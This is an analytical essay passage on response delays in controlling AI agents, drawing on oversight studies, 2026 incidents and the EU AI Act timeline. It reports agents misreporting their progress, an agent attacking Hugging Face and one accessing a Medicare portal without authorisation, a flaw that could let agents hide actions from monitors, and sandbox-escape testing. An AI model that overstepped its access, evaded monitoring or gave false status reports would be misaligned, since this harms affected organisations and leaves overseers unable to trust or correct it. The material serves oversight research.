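A limit only covers what its designers thought to measure. Knight had a control that rejected orders at prices too far from the market's, but the orders that caused the loss were priced close enough to pass. There were far too many of them, and no control compared the number of shares going out with the number customers had ordered. A market-wide halt would not have helped either, because Knight was buying some shares and selling others, so its trades did not all push prices in the same direction.

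Firms can learn from such failures, but they often fix only the fault that caused the last one. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the real market. The firm corrected the system responsible and added an item to a checklist but, according to the SEC, did not ask whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. When an unforeseen fault occurs, someone still has to work out what is happening, however long that takes. A general rule, such as disconnecting any system whose behaviour nobody can explain within a minute, limits the damage in the meantime.

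Irreversible harm is a more basic difficulty. After the flash crash, the exchanges undid some of the damage by cancelling the most extreme share trades, but a government cannot undo infections. When it orders a lockdown, most of the people who will fill the hospitals over the next two weeks have already caught the virus. The government can allow for them by choosing a low threshold, as in the example of the intensive-care beds. This reduces the number of deaths, but some people will still die of infections they caught before the threshold was reached.

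When even one case is too many, limiting the number of cases is not enough, and the barrier has to come before the harm. Knight's monitoring screen showed trades after they happened, while the SEC's rule requires a check before an order leaves the firm. The closest equivalent in an epidemic is quarantine for travellers, which can keep a virus out only if it begins before the first infected person arrives.

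## How fast people and institutions have responded to AI since 2025

Nobody keeps a precise record of how quickly people respond when AI systems go wrong. But since 2025 researchers have watched people supervise AI agents, companies have published the dates of several serious incidents, and parts of the European Union's AI law have started to apply. From these we can roughly estimate the loop delay, the time from detecting a problem to the response taking effect, for a single supervisor, a company and a state.

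### How long an agent runs alone

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs, edit files or use websites over many steps without a new instruction for each one. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed many more developers. Their main results cover 86 systems that were in use or on trial in 2025. Of the 60 systems for which they had step counts, 68 percent took ten or fewer steps before a person had to intervene, and 47 percent took fewer than five.

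These limits show that most of the agents wait for people, but they don't measure anyone's reaction time, because designers chose them. An agent that stops after ten steps and does nothing until someone approves its work can't get more than ten steps ahead of its supervisor, however slowly the supervisor answers. Most of the organisations could tolerate the delay. About two-thirds of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and some teams ran requests in hourly or overnight batches.

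Noticing a mistake can take much longer than approving a step. One team's agent handles requests to health insurers, and the team learns of the agent's errors only through financial losses or late approvals for patients. Pan and colleagues also warn against treating their percentages as fixed. They recruited largely through their own professional networks, and the survey ended in October 2025.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has more recent data on Claude Code, the company's programming agent. After a typical instruction, the agent works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The longest one in a thousand of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat.

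As users gained experience, they let the agent act without any manual approval more often, from about 20 percent of sessions for new users to more than 40 percent for people who had used it for 750 sessions. They also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. Beginners mostly check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and correct it. In control terms, experienced users have replaced a barrier with feedback, so their own delay starts to affect how well they control the agent.

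Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still paying attention, which is plausible, but an interruption rate is hard to interpret without an error rate. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 20 percent of an expert's turns, because experts set harder tasks, and in 6 percent of a beginner's. An expert who interrupts 9 percent of turns would then miss more than half of the errors, while a beginner who interrupts 5 percent could catch five out of six. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In a sample that Claude classified, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

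Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimates that 73 percent of the actions involved a person in some way and that 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, were irreversible, so correcting them afterwards would not work. Claude made these classifications too, and Anthropic can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later.

### The gap between an error and its first symptom

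Even a supervisor who reacts at once may act late, because a fault can go unseen for much of a run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to find the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault occurred 18 percent of the way through the run, and the median gap before a visible symptom was 67 percent of the run. In a half-hour run, the fault would typically occur after about five minutes and show about twenty minutes later.

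In one run in a simulated company, an agent had to ask a colleague where some files were. It sent the message to the wrong person and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing done. Anyone who glanced at it would have thought the agent was waiting for an unhelpful colleague.

In 72 percent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 percent of runs, but no response removed the error. Undoing the agent's own steps would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

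These figures come only from failed runs, so they can't show how often agents catch their own mistakes. A language model traced the failures to their origins. Wang and colleagues compared its results with human labels for 88 runs, and in 37 the model placed the origin earlier than the step people had marked as decisive. They argue that the two labels mark different things, which is reasonable, but the exact size of the gap depends on accepting the model's labels.

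If an AI agent makes an error early in a task, people can save time by checking its work before it finishes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents and found that most checked the result, traced the error, corrected it and then had the agent redo everything after it. If an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of a 30-step task, it has to redo 25 steps if the user checks only at the end, but five if the user also checks at step 10.

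Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules such checks to minimize the expected total time to a correct result. In a test with 48 people, participants finished about 14 percent faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred the extra checks. The model suits tasks where a mistake only wastes time. It doesn't help much if people check but miss the error.

### Checking without finding the error

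People often fail to notice an AI agent's mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to calculate a family's savings from annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In another task, a participant believed the agent's log when it said the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

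The researchers then designed an interface that lists what the task requires and what the agent has assumed. Twelve people used it to look for errors in finished work. They found errors about 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people who had missed one with the old interface. With only twelve participants, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. An organisation that measured only how quickly its staff find errors would have judged the new interface a success.

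*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people overseeing an agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but their success at finding defects varied a lot. A manager who counted tests or approvals would have concluded that the participants were supervising well. Anthropic's interruption rates are limited as a measure of oversight in the same way, because they show that people acted but not whether they acted on the right thing.

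### An agent in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on people who use agents in their daily work comes from *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 field study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society. They observed biologists and computer scientists testing whether agents could do ordinary laboratory analysis. They divide oversight into steering (setting instructions and limits before the work starts), monitoring in real time, and auditing afterwards.

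In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies walked with a light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted range, and the team first counted it as a success. When they reviewed the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent all the others, and that this fly happened to walk at close to the average speed. Auditing the result would never have revealed the error, and the same method might have given a badly wrong answer for the next batch of flies.

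But auditing the whole process takes a lot of time. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at a normal pace, longer than many people would need to look up the answer themselves.

For live monitoring, the lead researcher, Ryo, showed how a single graph could replace much of this reading. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so two lines showing their positions should rise and fall in opposite phase. If they don't, something has already gone wrong. The graph can't reveal every fault. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them may shift every label by one video frame, and the graph would still look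 fine.

The team set agents tasks and examined the records afterwards, rather than watching the agents while they ran. The graph is therefore a good example of what a supervisor could watch, but the study doesn't show how quickly anyone would respond to it.

Steering, like feedforward, avoids the delay by acting in advance. The team disagreed about how much to tell the agent. With brief instructions, the agent had to choose more of the method itself and was more likely to choose badly. With full instructions, the scientists had already done much of the thinking, and one member asked whether that amounted to cheating on a test of the agent's ability. Ordinary users face the same choice for a different reason, since they gain little by delegating a task if they have to spell out every step.

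Long use of AI agents may also make people worse at supervising them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who see one request after another stop reading what they approve. It also argues that people who rely on AI lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge made this point about plant operators in 1983 and called it an irony of automation. Much of the newer evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, so the size of the effect among people who supervise agents is uncertain. If the effect is large, people who have worked with agents for ten years would have longer delays than those measured among today's users.

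### Incidents in 2026

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight also happens above the level of the individual user. Developers and compliance officers review data collected over days or weeks and change the system to prevent future harm. Several incidents in 2026 give an idea of how long this takes at the companies that build the most capable models.

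| Incident | Took place | Developer knew | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of three organisations by Anthropic's models | From April | By 30 July | Public, 30 July |
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | US government, 10 September |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By Hugging Face, 16 July |
| Internet access by an OpenAI research model | 20 September | 20 September | Public, by 25 September |

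Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, and moved to contain them. That was nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face had made it public, so Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The dates for Anthropic's incidents come from the company's disclosure, as the Anadolu Agency reported it on 31 July.

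Detection took up most of the delay in the Medicare case. OpenAI learned of the access in August, six to eleven weeks after it happened depending on the exact day, and informed the government 10 to 40 days later. A quicker decision would have saved at most 40 of the 84 days. In September, by contrast, OpenAI noticed and acted on the same day.

This is weak evidence that OpenAI became much faster between June and September. The September incident happened in a training run that staff were presumably watching closely, after two months of alarm about such events. Incidents found through a later search also necessarily have long delays. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the dates of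 most of those cases are not public.

Suppose a company's agents cause ten incidents in June. Staff find five of them after a day and miss the rest, so the average recorded delay is one day. If a review finds the other five in September, about 80 days after they happened, the average rises to about 40 days, even though staff have not become slower. Without the review, the recorded average would stay at one day. The four delays in the table therefore probably understate the delay across all incidents, because they leave out incidents that nobody has detected.

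Companies also decide what to publish about themselves, and outsiders can check only some of it. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, so any count of incidents from before it was fixed could have missed some. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

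A fix can also exist long before it protects anyone. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. Brotli's programmers had corrected the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version, so users stayed exposed for months. The decision and the correction came before detection, and only the last part of the loop, getting the fix to users, was slow.

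### Pauses as corrections

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in *TIME* on 18 August, reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), describes a two-week pause in one kind of training and a longer delay to its largest planned run, which started again on 28 August. The announcement came 29 days after OpenAI had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The decision may have taken less time, since OpenAI could have paused training before announcing it.

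The second pause began on the day of the September incident and covered nearly all work with OpenAI's most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the weaknesses they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. OpenAI made this public on 23 October.

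Anthropic also slowed some of its work. It said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

Pausing AI agents corrects problems in much the way a trading halt does. It takes effect almost at once, and staff can then spend weeks finding a fault without it getting worse, because the agents are idle. But people chose these pauses themselves instead of leaving the decision to a preset rule.

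A pause can't undo what has already happened or remove its cause. Each of these pauses was voluntary and applied only to the company that chose it. They were also short. Eleven days is long compared with anything an agent does in one session, but it barely affects a trend with a doubling time of months. For someone who thinks the whole field is moving too fast, the pauses are evidence that a company can stop, but not much more.

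In late September, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope. OpenAI found the problem before any customer used the model, so the public could not be harmed by how slowly OpenAI corrected it. But a check before release protects only against what happens after release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation, and the September incident happened during training.

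### From proposal to enforcement

The European Union's AI Act is the most complete legislative response to AI. Work on it began well before the recent wave of AI agents.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply |
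| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| December 2027 | Duties for most high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products apply (originally August 2027) |

The EU took 39 months to decide on the AI Act, from proposal to entry into force. Another 24 months passed before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which can be used for many different tasks, like those behind ChatGPT. Most of this second delay was deliberate, to give companies and regulators time to prepare.

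The start of detection is harder to date. The original proposal had no rules aimed at general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The duties began to apply 32 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the power to enforce them took effect after 44 months. By that measure, the legislature was faster than the full timetable suggests, mostly because it already had a suitable bill in progress. A country without such a bill would probably have needed longer.

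The postponed duties include human oversight of high-risk systems, which Article 14 of the Act requires, as Gaube and colleagues note. That duty will now apply 79 months after the Commission proposed the Act. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, the law that postponed it took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

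The same institutions that took more than three years to pass the Act amended it in about eight months. An amendment is simpler than a new law, and this one had a pressing deadline, but the speed of the change still shows that much of a legislature's delay is not fixed. The amendment gave companies more time, though it also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which apply from December 2026.

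### How fast is AI growing?

We need to compare these delays with the speed of whatever people are trying to control, and for AI that speed depends on what is measured. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The table shows it alongside some measures of AI use.

| Measure | Period | Approximate doubling time |
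|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | 2019–2025 | 7 months |
| METR's time horizon | Since 2024 | 3–4 months |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | End of 2025 to August 2026 | 8 months |
| Share of US firms using AI | Eight months to 2026 | 28 months |

The faster figure for the time horizon combines the 89 days given in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) with later estimates of about four months from the UK's AI Security Institute. The revenue figures, which show a rise from over $20 billion a year to over $40 billion, come from Sherwood News and *The Business Times*. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) discusses the census data on firms. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that growth rate, it would double in a little over two years.

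Among programmers, use has spread much faster. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Programming also accounts for about half of the agent actions that Anthropic sees from its business customers. A regulator would therefore underestimate AI use in software by looking only at the average for all firms, and overestimate it in the rest of the economy by looking only at software.

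The time horizon needs the most care because, as Zhu and Cai (2026) stress in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, it describes how hard a task is for a person, not how long an agent can safely work unattended. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, and few employers would accept a success rate of 50 percent. In early 2026, METR put the horizon of one of Anthropic's models at nearly five hours, while only one in a thousand stretches of work in Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two numbers are not directly comparable, since a model may finish in minutes what takes a person hours.

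METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In May 2026, it estimated that an Anthropic model had a horizon of at least 16 hours, so these tasks can't show whether the trend has continued, sped up or slowed down for the newest models.

### Nine doublings of what?

Dividing a delay by a doubling time gives the number of doublings that pass before a response takes effect. The Commission gained its enforcement powers 63 months after it proposed the AI Act. At one doubling every seven months, the time horizon doubled nine times in that period, a roughly 500-fold increase. Proportional correction of the lake's weed failed once the delay exceeded 1.44 doublings. If the comparison were fair, the AI Act's delay would have been far too long for it to work.

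The comparison with the lake isn't fair, because the lake's managers had a target and nobody has set one for the time horizon. The AI Act doesn't limit how long a task a model may complete, and the Commission doesn't tighten its rules whenever METR publishes a new figure. Customers also want models that can complete longer tasks, which means much of the rise is intended. A growing benchmark score can make a harm more likely or more severe, but it isn't a deviation from a target that a controller is trying to correct.

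The ratio also depends on the measure used. Measuring by the doubling time of firms' AI use lowers it from nine to a little over two. That figure has the same defect, since no government is trying to hold the share of firms that use AI at 18 percent.

The Act lags behind current technology, as the out-of-date maps lagged behind the roads, but this lag is not an instability. If AI systems come to do most of the work of building their successors, each gain in capability will contribute more to the next. Even then, the ratio would describe a failure of control only if someone were trying to hold capability at a certain level or rate.

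A better quantity for the ratio would be a harm that people are trying to limit, such as the number of organisations that agents break into each month. Nobody has published a doubling time for that number. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 organisations can't be used to calculate one, because it comes from a search that began in July. A rise in the monthly count during the search could mean that agents were causing more incidents or that staff were getting better at finding them.

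The time horizon could become a controlled quantity if companies agreed to limit the pace of progress, as advocates of pacing propose. The agreement would set a target, regulators would compare new models with it, and measurement delays would matter a great deal. METR's current test would be poorly suited to this, because its results become unreliable at about the level the most capable models have already reached.
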